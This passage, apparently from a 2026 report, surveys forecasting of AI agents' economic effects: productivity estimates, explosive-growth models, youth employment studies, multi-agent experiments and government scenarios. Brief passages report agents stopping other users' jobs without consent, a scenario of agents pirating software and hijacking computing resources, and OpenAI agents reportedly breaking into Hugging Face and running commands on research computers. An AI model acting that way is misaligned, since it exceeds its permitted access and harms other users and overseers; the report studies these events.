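Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had agents review one another's code, told reviewers to look for safety problems, opened a group chat and told every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file, and to write a document setting out what safety required. With both measures in place, teams on the sepsis task did about as well as single agents. On the news task, teams using Opus 4.6 still scored eight points lower than single agents.

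The agents' failure to review each other's work effectively weakens the case for simply handing inspection to agents, at least where the danger lies in the whole system and each agent sees only its own part. It also limits what a firm can learn by testing one agent. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, three points, on the news task, so neither its general ability nor its result on one task would have predicted its result on the other. All five models came from Anthropic, and both programming tasks forced a choice between safety and a business goal. Teams may behave more like single agents when safety and the business goal do not conflict.

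## Estimating effects on society and separating them from smaller scales

A firm's gain from agents can be larger or smaller than society's. If the firm wins customers from a rival, part of its gain is the rival's loss. If competition makes it cut prices, its customers gain too. To forecast effects on a whole economy, economists either add up savings on individual tasks or model how the economy grows. They also look for early effects by comparing workers or firms that AI has affected to different degrees, but these comparisons are hard to turn into an estimate for society.

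### Adding up savings on tasks

The best-known sum of this kind is in Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it. As a formula,

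productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value. He assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early trials of AI assistants suggested that AI would save 27% of labour costs. Since labour accounts for just over half the cost of such tasks, this would save 14.4% of their total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

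These inputs describe assistants that helped people with their tasks, but the agents of 2026 finish many tasks alone. The table's second row replaces Acemoglu's 23% with 46%, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help. The later rows use invented inputs.

| Assumption | Share of all tasks | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
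| Agents take over 46% of the tasks AI could affect | 9.2% | 14.4% | 1.3% |
| They also cut labour costs on those tasks by 90% | 9.2% | 48% | 4.4% |
| They take over all the tasks AI could affect | 20% | 48% | 9.6% |
| They take over half of all tasks in the economy | 50% | 48% | 24% |

Spread over ten years, the last row is 2.2% a year, more than 30 times Acemoglu's figure. None of the rows is a forecast. OpenAI's success rate comes from research inside one company, and checking the work of an agent that succeeds on 46% of tasks may still cost too much. But the table shows that the result depends almost entirely on two inputs, both of which have changed since 2024.

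Other economists made higher estimates, even for the AI of that time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on how widely firms adopt it and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Filippucci and colleagues estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points.

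The formula leaves out new products and new kinds of work. It estimates a one-time rise in productivity, so it misses any effect of AI on research, which could add further gains every year. It also treats tasks separately, so it misses the extra savings when an agent takes over a whole job and removes the bottlenecks that limit savings from automating parts of it.

The formula can also overestimate the effect of large changes. Suppose agents make a fifth of the economy ten times as productive, and people keep buying everything in the same proportions. Total output rises by 22%. That fifth now accounts for only 2.4% of costs, so a second tenfold increase in its productivity adds just 2%. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and Filippucci and colleagues found that it could limit the total gain from AI.

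### The case for explosive growth

In most economies, investment has diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to operate new machines. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, a company could buy the workers along with the machines, and doubling the economy's capital would double its output. The growth rate would then be

g = s × a − δ,

where s is the share of output that people invest, a is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If people invest 25% of output, three dollars of capital produce one dollar a year and 5% of capital wears out, growth is 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3%. Automating production is therefore not enough to make growth explode.

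The stronger argument also includes AI systems that do research. If they find ways to double the output from each unit of capital, growth rises to 11.7%, and if they quadruple it, growth reaches 28%. A richer economy can run more of these AI researchers, who raise output further, so the growth rate keeps climbing. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models with this feedback in 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

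Explosive growth could last a decade even if people always have to do some of the work, which would limit a whole economy just as it limits a firm. If output could rise only 20-fold, for example, an economy growing by 30% a year would take more than 11 years to reach that limit.

Physical constraints are a more serious obstacle. The equation assumes that investment turns into working capital at once, but power stations, mines and factories take years to build. It also requires robots that are as good at physical work as agents are at software work, and the time-horizon trend does not cover robots.

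Explosive growth might not make workers better off. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because its effects depend on how quickly people and institutions can change. The strongest version of this argument applies even if agents are capable. An organisation learns where an agent fails by using it for real work, and a hospital or a bank has to learn slowly because each failure can do serious harm. Laws, insurance and professional training also have to change, and better models do little to speed up courts or parliaments.

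A survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026, reported by Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France, provides some support. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, mainly in support functions, but most of the benefits they expected were still to come. Over the next three years, firms expected larger productivity gains and a moderate reduction in employment. Firms had therefore adopted AI quickly, and the delay was between adoption and most of the benefits. A study of employment at these firms in 2026 might find no job losses even if their expectations later came true.

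A large effect can be hard to notice if it arrives slowly. If the 24% gain in the last row of the table took forty years to arrive instead of ten, it would add about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would be hard to distinguish from the economy's usual ups and downs.

The argument is weakest for new firms, which can build their operations around agents from the start. If these firms take customers from established ones, an industry could change faster than any of the established firms in it. Agents might also do part of the reorganising. To judge which view is more accurate, a forecaster could track the market share of firms founded since 2023, because established firms might keep changing slowly in either case.

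### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. The respondents made forecasts first without conditions and then assuming that AI progress would be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

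| Group | Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Labour force participation, 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025 and would fall even without AI, because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues therefore compare the rapid scenario with the slow one. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% in the slow scenario and 4.2 points lower in the rapid one, a difference of about 11 million people in today's population. Most of this change would not show up in the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who stop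 looking for work. The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario.

Every group's median was far below the 30% growth that some models allow. The economists' most common reason was slow diffusion, and they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the result was about a one-in-seven chance that participation in 2050 would be below 45%.

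#### Disagreement about economics and about AI

Economists can disagree about growth because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement by splitting up the variance of the economists' combined forecasts. For GDP growth up to 2030, 84% of the variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Nearly all the rest (16.1%) came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario for AI progress, and only 0.3% came from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were.

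Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, arguing that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Both conclusions could be right, but about different groups. Suppose two economists give rapid progress a 10% and a 30% chance, and both think rapid progress would add one point to growth. Their overall growth forecasts then differ by 0.2 points. If both think it would add 20 points, their forecasts differ by four points. The median economist in the survey expected rapid progress to raise growth before 2030 only from 2.5% to 3.3%, so even large disagreements about the chance of rapid progress could hardly affect the forecasts.

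Respondents may also disagree about AI within the same scenario. One might imagine AI that only just qualifies as rapid progress while another imagines something far more capable, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small because respondents described the scenarios in similar ways.

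The survey closed before most of the AI progress of 2026. In February, members of the LEAP panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than before, but their economic forecasts were about the same. If economists think AI has little effect on growth, faster AI progress will not change their forecasts much, but evidence about AI's effects might. Much of the early evidence is about young workers.

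### Young workers in three countries

#### The United States

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10% (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

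This design removes the effect of anything that hits all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring, but not of other causes that affect the exposed occupations more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked several of these. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths hardly changed when they allowed for interest rates or left out computer occupations, but it halved, from 18 to 9 points, when they allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is better if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, while the larger is better if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that graduates learn from books, because the adjustment then removes part of AI's own effect.

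Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, they gained 13 points by mid-2020 and then lost 30, so about 13 points of the fall reversed the boom and the other 17 took them below their pre-pandemic level. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. From 2022 to 2024, the relative fall was 13.2 points in that sample but only 2.2 in a large national survey, with a confidence interval that included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the 19% as a description and do not claim that AI caused it.

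#### France

In October 2026 the Banque de France reported a similar pattern in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*. Since late 2022, French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in other occupations, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen.

These findings are consistent because hiring changes much faster than headcount. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees hires 100 people a year, 25 of them young. If it hires a fifth fewer young people and nobody in their place, after a year it has five fewer employees, or 0.5% of the total. If it hires five older people instead, its headcount does not change. Forecasters can use hiring data to detect an early change in who gets a job, but they need several more years of headcount data to learn whether there are fewer jobs.

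The American gap also came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

#### Canada

Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion in November, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reports that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would produce that pattern, and comparing jobs with more and less exposure to AI is a good way to detect it. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, had already warned that recent trends might reflect the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population change or trade tensions with the United States.

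AI can affect a small group even when a study finds no broad effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses, because 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than 10% of their sample. Even if AI had caused the entire 19% gap, total employment would be only about 1% lower. The Bank of Canada found no broad change in the structure of the labour market, but it did find some signs that work in the most exposed occupations was harder to get than in 2019.

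### From a gap between groups to an effect on society

Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the gap would not measure how many jobs AI had eliminated. The comparison uses less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened without AI. But a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group. This is a spillover, an effect of AI on people or firms that do not use it.

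The figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues are consistent with two very different effects of AI. The exposed occupations employed 57% of young workers in 2022, and total employment of young workers has since fallen by 2%. If AI had no effect on the other occupations, then without it young people's employment would have grown by 10% in both groups, and they would have about 12% more jobs than they have now. If AI only moved young people from one group of occupations to the other, they would have the same number of jobs without it. Both possibilities produce a gap of 19% between the groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers were not switching between the groups any more than before, but this does not rule out the second possibility, because someone who takes a first job in a shop instead of an exposed occupation has not switched.

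Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't raises other problems. A Banque de France (2026) analysis found that euro-area manufacturing and services firms using AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. AI may have helped them grow, but firms that already plan to expand may also be more willing to buy new technology. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found a fall in early-career employment like the American one, but no strong link with whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. That counts against the simplest explanation, in which employers adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. AI could still have affected firms that lost business to adopters, or firms that stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it soon.

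An adopter can also grow by taking customers from a rival. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people. One adopts agents, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 85. Comparing the two firms' employment growth puts the adopter 25 percentage points ahead, although total employment has fallen from 200 to 195. Randomly choosing which firm gets the agents would not fix this, because the rival would still lose customers. The experiment in which startups nearly doubled their revenue by learning how other firms had reorganised around AI therefore cannot show how much of the increase was new to the economy.

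A study of a whole industry covers competing firms too. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has fallen over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added has risen. This would happen if agents raised programmers' output faster than demand for software grew. But a whole industry has no similar group without AI to compare it with, so an earlier hiring boom could also explain the fall in jobs.

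Comparing individuals gives forecasters many observations but misses spillovers. National figures include spillovers, but there is nothing to compare them with. Comparing cities or regions is a reasonable compromise, since most people who change occupation stay in the same area, though it would still miss effects that spread across the country, such as lower software prices.

### When everybody has an agent

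Some effects change direction at a larger scale. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person in a team their own agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, act for everybody. In one of its four settings, 4 to 16 researchers had AI jobs to run overnight and shared a budget too small to run them all. The agents had to work out from their users' messages which jobs mattered most.

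| Model | Separate agents that could not communicate | Separate agents that could communicate | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 12% | 32% |

The figures are shares of the most valuable set of jobs that the budget allowed. Agents in larger teams often did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents in teams of four took some action, but only 10% did in teams of 16. Teams also used tokens on jobs they never finished.

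An agent that served one researcher, with nobody competing for the budget, did better than teams of eight or 16. A trial on that one researcher would have made personal agents look like a good investment, and scaling up its result would have led a laboratory to the wrong choice between an agent for each person and one agent for all. Paliskara and colleagues did not test a group without agents, so their results don't show that personal agents are worse than none.

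A loss for one person could also accompany a gain for the group. Agents using GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs where this happened usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario.

The direction of the effect depended on the rules as well as the scale. In another setting, patients' agents competed for appointments at a fully booked clinic. Separate Opus 5 agents handled 70.5% of urgent cases successfully, while the coordinator handled 84.3%. Paliskara and colleagues then told the separate agents to book a same-day visit before ending the call and to act on information from relatives, and their success rate rose to 95.3%.

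Groups can also get different results when their members behave the same way on average. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), 24 groups of nine agents decided whether to request a shared resource. Each agent saw a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Agents using OpenAI's model Sol made 160 requests when the numbers were the same and 158 when they differed. But no group completed all eight of its jobs when the numbers were the same, and nine groups did when they differed.

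For example, suppose the resource can handle six requests from each group. If two groups make six requests each, all 12 are fulfilled, but if one makes nine and the other three, only nine are fulfilled. On average, agents are equally likely to make a request in both cases, so a forecast based on average behaviour would miss the difference.

### How society responds

People and governments react to the effects of agents, and their reactions change how widely agents are used. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, which reduced adoption abroad even though the models' capabilities and firms' demand for them had not changed. Public opinion could lead to other restrictions. According to the French Treasury, 62% of French people think AI puts jobs at risk.

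Some policy responses to AI agents could affect employment as much as the agents do. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast the effects of six policies. The median economist thought that paying every American adult $1,000 a month, funded by a sales tax, would lower labour force participation in 2030 by two percentage points, almost as much as the 2.2-point difference in forecast participation between slow and rapid AI progress that year. The median economist also thought that guaranteeing a federal job to anyone who wanted one would raise participation by one point, or by two if AI progress was rapid.

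Many respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely in the long run, so their forecasts for 2050 may include the effects of laws not yet passed. If some economists expected rapid progress to bring in a basic income, some of the 11 million people missing from the labour force would have left because they could afford to, and others because agents had taken their jobs. Both groups would lower the participation rate in the same way, but they would probably feel very differently about leaving work.

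## Writing scenarios when probabilities are hard to give

A forecaster has little evidence to use when asked how likely it is that agents will put so many people out of work that voters demand a basic income. No trend leads up to such an event, and no expert has a record of predicting similar ones. Governments and companies still have to plan for it. Many use scenarios to find out where a plan would fail and which assumptions it depends on. Some planners describe several contrasting futures without giving them probabilities. Others write one detailed story with dates, which readers can later compare with events.

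### Building a set

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British policymakers five scenarios for the future of AI. Its staff first chose the six factors that matter most to that future and are most uncertain: capability, distribution (how many companies and countries have the best models, and who can use them), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. An earlier set treated labour displacement as part of adoption, but the office separated them after reviewers' comments because firms can use AI widely without replacing many workers.

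The staff then defined two plausible extremes for each factor in 2030 and scored outcomes between them from 1 to 5. Even at the lowest score for capability, AI would be much more capable than in 2026.

Even with only two outcomes each, six factors allow 64 combinations. For the earlier set, which had five factors and so 32 combinations, the office compared every outcome with every other and dropped combinations that made no sense. For example, experts thought people were unlikely to trust AI systems with safety problems, which made heavy use and poor safety an implausible combination. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 set is a revision of those five.

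| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The five scenarios follow three technological paths. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows, and in 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues until AI matches most people at most of these tasks. In Take-Off, AI automates its own research and outperforms experts at nearly all of them.

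In the table, adoption is at least 4 wherever capability is 3 or more, so no scenario covers very capable agents that most organisations hardly use. The office acknowledges that this could happen and would probably mean fewer lost jobs. In late 2026 agents can finish week-long tasks in tests, while only a quarter of American firms use AI. The missing scenario therefore looks more like the present than some of those in the table, and it is worth adding when planning with them.

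### The same agents in two economies

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score and almost the same description of what AI can do. In both, AI can complete projects that would take a person a month or longer. The scenarios differ in how people use it.

In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. A typical office worker directs a team of agents and earns more, although some workers lose skills they no longer practise. Lower-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding. Most firms use agents to produce more with about the same staff. Unemployment stays stable, and economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

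In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, starting in 2029. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs, often at lower pay, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Employers still want experienced experts but hire few beginners. Large companies can operate with very few people, but the country hardly benefits, because people without wages spend less and much of the profit goes to two American AI companies.

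A finance ministry could therefore have a completely accurate forecast of capability and still not know whether to expect a boom or a slump. The comparison also shows how each firm could gain from cutting staff while the combined cuts reduce the spending that all firms depend on.

### Testing a plan and choosing early signs

Planners stress-test a plan by asking, for each scenario, whether it would still work and who would gain or lose. Suppose a government wants to pay for more programming degrees. AI writes all or nearly all code on the slow and middle paths, and is far better than people at software engineering in Take-Off. A degree that mainly teaches students to write code would therefore fail in all five scenarios. A degree in framing problems and checking results would do better in Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Augmented Growth, where people still do that work. In the other two, its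 graduates would struggle to find a first job, so the government might add paid placements.

Planners can also work backwards from a future they want to the steps that would lead there, or test a plan against a shock. For example, the office suggests asking what would happen if checks agreed between governments and AI companies failed because nobody can evaluate a general system in every use.

Britain's health department adapted the scenarios for its planning. It kept only the three with a capability score of 3 or more, because it considered advanced AI a safe assumption and wanted to know how the health service would use it. Progress since June has supported that assumption. But a hospital plan tested only on those three scenarios could still fail if agents prove unreliable in hospitals.

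The Government Office for Science tells users to decide what they would monitor, but does not supply a list of early signs. A good early sign differs between scenarios well before the outcome that matters. Unemployment would distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy too late, because the large job losses start only in 2029. Hiring of beginners at firms that already use agents heavily should differ sooner. The lag between the best models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also be a useful sign, because it is about 18 months in Transformation Economy and much shorter in Open Frontier.

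### The OECD's four classes, one year on

In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe only what AI will be able to do. They sort the possibilities into four classes, in which progress stalls, as with passenger aircraft speeds; slows, as with antibiotic discovery; continues, as with computer chips; or accelerates, as with DNA sequencing. They use evidence up to October 2025 and give no probabilities, though the experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues".

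Each class includes a 50% time horizon for software tasks in mid-2030. The starting point was GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes, at a time when horizons seemed to be doubling every seven months. The figures are easy to misread because the extrapolation counts a month as 43,830 minutes, which makes each day 24 hours of work. "24 days" therefore means 576 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

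METR's time horizon had reached about 40 hours, a working week, by November 2026. Even the rule for accelerating progress, applied from October 2025, would have given only about 9 hours by then, or 14 after allowing for METR's later upward revision of GPT-5's horizon. The last column of the table applies the same four rules starting from 40 hours in November 2026.

| Class | Rule for the horizon | Published figure for mid-2030 | Same rule restarted from 40 hours |
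|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours | 80 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days (48 hours) | About 630 hours |
| Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days (576 hours) | About 2,800 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month (730 hours) | About 21,000 hours |

If progress slowed from now on exactly as Hobbs and colleagues imagined, agents would still slightly exceed the level given for "continues". Restarted from now, the rules for that slowdown also begin with a seven-month doubling time, about twice as long as the recent one. The largest numbers should not be taken literally, because the paper treats the time horizon as meaningless beyond a month and METR's tasks could not measure one that long.

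For software, the evidence has ruled out the first class as written, in which the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. A plateau could still begin next year, but at a much higher level. The "Slows" class has also become unlikely, because agents have almost reached the figure it gives for 2030. Its description of how people work with AI has proved more accurate, since people in 2026 still mostly define the tasks clearly, supply the context and review important decisions.

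"Accelerates" has become more likely. One of the paper's arguments against it was METR's trial from early 2025, in which AI slowed experienced developers down. METR has since estimated that AI caused most of a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic. Another argument was that AI lacked creative solutions to new problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens that argument, though people helped with the proof, and Epoch AI's agents failed to invent a good training method on their own. *METR Time Horizons*, however, predicts that in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power, the growth of horizons will slow from tenfold a year.

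It is still unclear how fast robots will improve. The paper scores nine abilities, including physical manipulation, and one of its variants is an AI that is excellent at digital work and poor at everything else. The distance that self-driving cars could cover without help was doubling only every 20 months. A company that runs warehouses could still reasonably plan for slow progress in robotics.

### What the 2023 scenarios caught and missed

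The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) was mostly written in 2023, so it can now be compared with events. Its most accurate guess was in the scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI", where agents pursue their goals with little regard for side effects, pirating software and hijacking other people's computing resources. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers.

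The scenario was wrong about where this would happen. In it, open-source developers built the agents in the late 2020s by combining several narrower systems, then released them to everyone. The real agents belonged to a leading company, which was testing them. A government that relied on the scenario would have watched public releases and paid too little attention to what companies do before release.

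The scenarios also included turning points for 2025, and the main ones did not occur. In one scenario, a conflict cut off the supply of advanced chips. Instead, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres led developers to concentrate on narrow systems for particular industries, and robots and driverless vehicles caused much of the disruption. In reality, developers turned general models into agents. The early signs of disruption are among young people in office jobs, and their cause is still disputed.

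The lowest scenario in the 2023 set, "AI Disappoints", was too low, which is the same kind of error most people have made when forecasting benchmark scores. In that scenario, the big companies have only just moved beyond advanced generative AI by 2030. The office has since replaced it with "Slow Burn", because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. "AI 'Wild West'" had a capability score of 3, but the office gave its successor, "Open Frontier", a score of only 1 because it wanted that scenario to represent a slowdown.

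The revision also exposed an inconsistency that comparing every pair of outcomes had not caught. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" combined widespread job losses with a score of only 3 for use. Its successor scores 5 for adoption, because AI can hardly replace workers across the economy unless most firms use it.

### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a single story. In it, AI companies fully automate coding around the start of 2027, and by the end of that year AI systems doing AI research have produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The story gives many numbers tied to dates, so its authors could check it against what happened.

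Lifland and Kokotajlo expressed the result as a percentage of the predicted pace. A measure scores 100% if it reaches its predicted value on time and 50% if it takes twice as long. Measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65%. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, after a preliminary look at newer data.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
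| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score was the worst miss of the three. The story had it rising 13 points from 72%, but it rose 2.5. Most of the descriptions were more accurate. Personal-assistant agents struggled to find users, as predicted, while coding agents began making large changes by themselves. The verdicts on these descriptions deserve less weight than the numbers, because the authors graded their own work and a loosely worded sentence is easier to call correct.

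Readers can use the overall pace to adjust the story's dates. In the story, the period from automated coding to superintelligence runs from the start to the end of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than the 65% pace gives, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

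Such a calculation assumes that everything stays behind the story by the same proportion. In February the authors judged that AI was speeding up research less than in the story, but after METR's assessment of Anthropic they judged that the speed-up was five months ahead of the story. AI's contribution to research drives the second half of AI 2027, so it matters more for the later dates than a coding benchmark does.

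How accurate a scenario looks can depend on which of its predictions is graded. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* compared GPT-5's 80% time horizon of 25 minutes with a graph from AI 2027 that showed four hours by the end of the year, and described the gap as strong evidence against the story's accelerating curve. The AI 2027 team later found an error in the graph. In its February grading, the team found that horizons had grown at 66% of the pace drawn on the graph, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model behind it.

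### Detail and probability

Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The forecasters gave the second scenario a higher probability, which cannot be right, because any future with both events includes the suspension.

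The same thing can happen to a reader of Transformation Economy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AI reaching the middle path or beyond by 2030 is 0.6. If it does, the chance that most firms adopt it is 0.5, and if they do, the chance that it mainly replaces workers is also 0.5. The probability of all three is 0.15. Adding that two American companies hold nearly the whole market (0.3) and that profits leaving the country cancel most of its growth (0.4) lowers the probability to 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.018.

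Defenders of detailed scenarios can reply that a scenario is useful even if only part of it comes true. A ministry preparing for mass unemployment should care about the 15%, which covers every future with those three features, whoever owns the AI companies. The last two details matter for its tax forecasts, and it can plan for them separately. This reply works only if readers separate the three features from the other details, which is harder when the story is well told.

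The stronger defence of detail is that it makes errors visible. Lifland and Kokotajlo could tell they were wrong about SWE-bench because they had written down a number. Slow Burn would be much harder to grade, because its main claim about the economy is that AI brings "minimal economic uplift".

### Sets that give no probabilities

A reader shown five scenarios may treat each as having a 20% chance. Progress is slow in two of the five British scenarios, so that reader would give a slowdown a 40% chance, which is hard to defend after the progress of 2026. A set of scenarios may also include extreme futures on purpose. CFG's *The future of AI* chooses its five scenarios, which range from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion, to be diverse and thought-provoking as well as plausible.

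The Government Office for Science answers that some uncertainty cannot be reduced to a calculation, and that its scenarios are for testing plans. This is a good answer when a small change would save a plan that fails in one scenario, because the planner can make the change without knowing how likely the scenario is.

Decisions about expensive measures do need probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. Suppose a retraining programme costs £2 billion and would save £20 billion if unemployment reached recession levels, as it does in two of the five scenarios. The programme is worth funding if the chance of that is above 10%. Giving the five scenarios equal weight would put the chance at 40% and make the decision look easy. A minister who thinks the chance is 15% should still fund the programme, but one who thinks it is 5% should not. To reach a decision together, ministers need to agree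 only on whether the chance is above 10%.

### Stories that may change events

A vivid story can also affect the events it describes. In Take-Off, the United States and China race to build the most powerful AI and neglect safety. An official who finds this convincing might decide that a race is unavoidable and argue for joining it, or might push for an agreement to prevent one. Either effect would be difficult to measure, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the story, and may well be small compared with the effect of commercial pressure.

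Planners can reduce the risk by including a scenario in which people avoid the danger. The office deliberately included no favourable scenario in its 2023 set, and added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to balance risks and opportunities. It also leaves new action by the British government out of every scenario, so that readers can ask what such action would change. If the government does respond well, anyone who treated the scenarios as forecasts will therefore have expected too much harm.

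The same problem affects grading. If companies slowed down because a story alarmed them, its dates would turn out wrong even if its account of the danger had been correct. A grader should therefore record whether anyone took the action the story was meant to encourage, and score the dates separately from the conditions they depended on.

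## Choosing, combining and updating forecasts

Most questions that firms and ministries ask about AI agents involve several kinds of uncertainty. For example, whether a bank will need fewer programmers in 2029 depends on how fast agents improve, how the bank uses them and how much software its customers want. A forecaster can split such a question into parts, choose a method for each and combine the results.

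| Kind of question | Main method | Check | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measured quantity with a steady history, such as next year's time horizon | Extend the trend, giving weight to more than one growth rate | Hide the latest data and try to predict them | Relying on an old, slower rate |
| A first-time event, such as the first AI proof of a famous conjecture | Ask experts, and count the targets and the attempts | Compare with earlier forecasts of similar firsts | Judging by the typical target and so giving too late a date |
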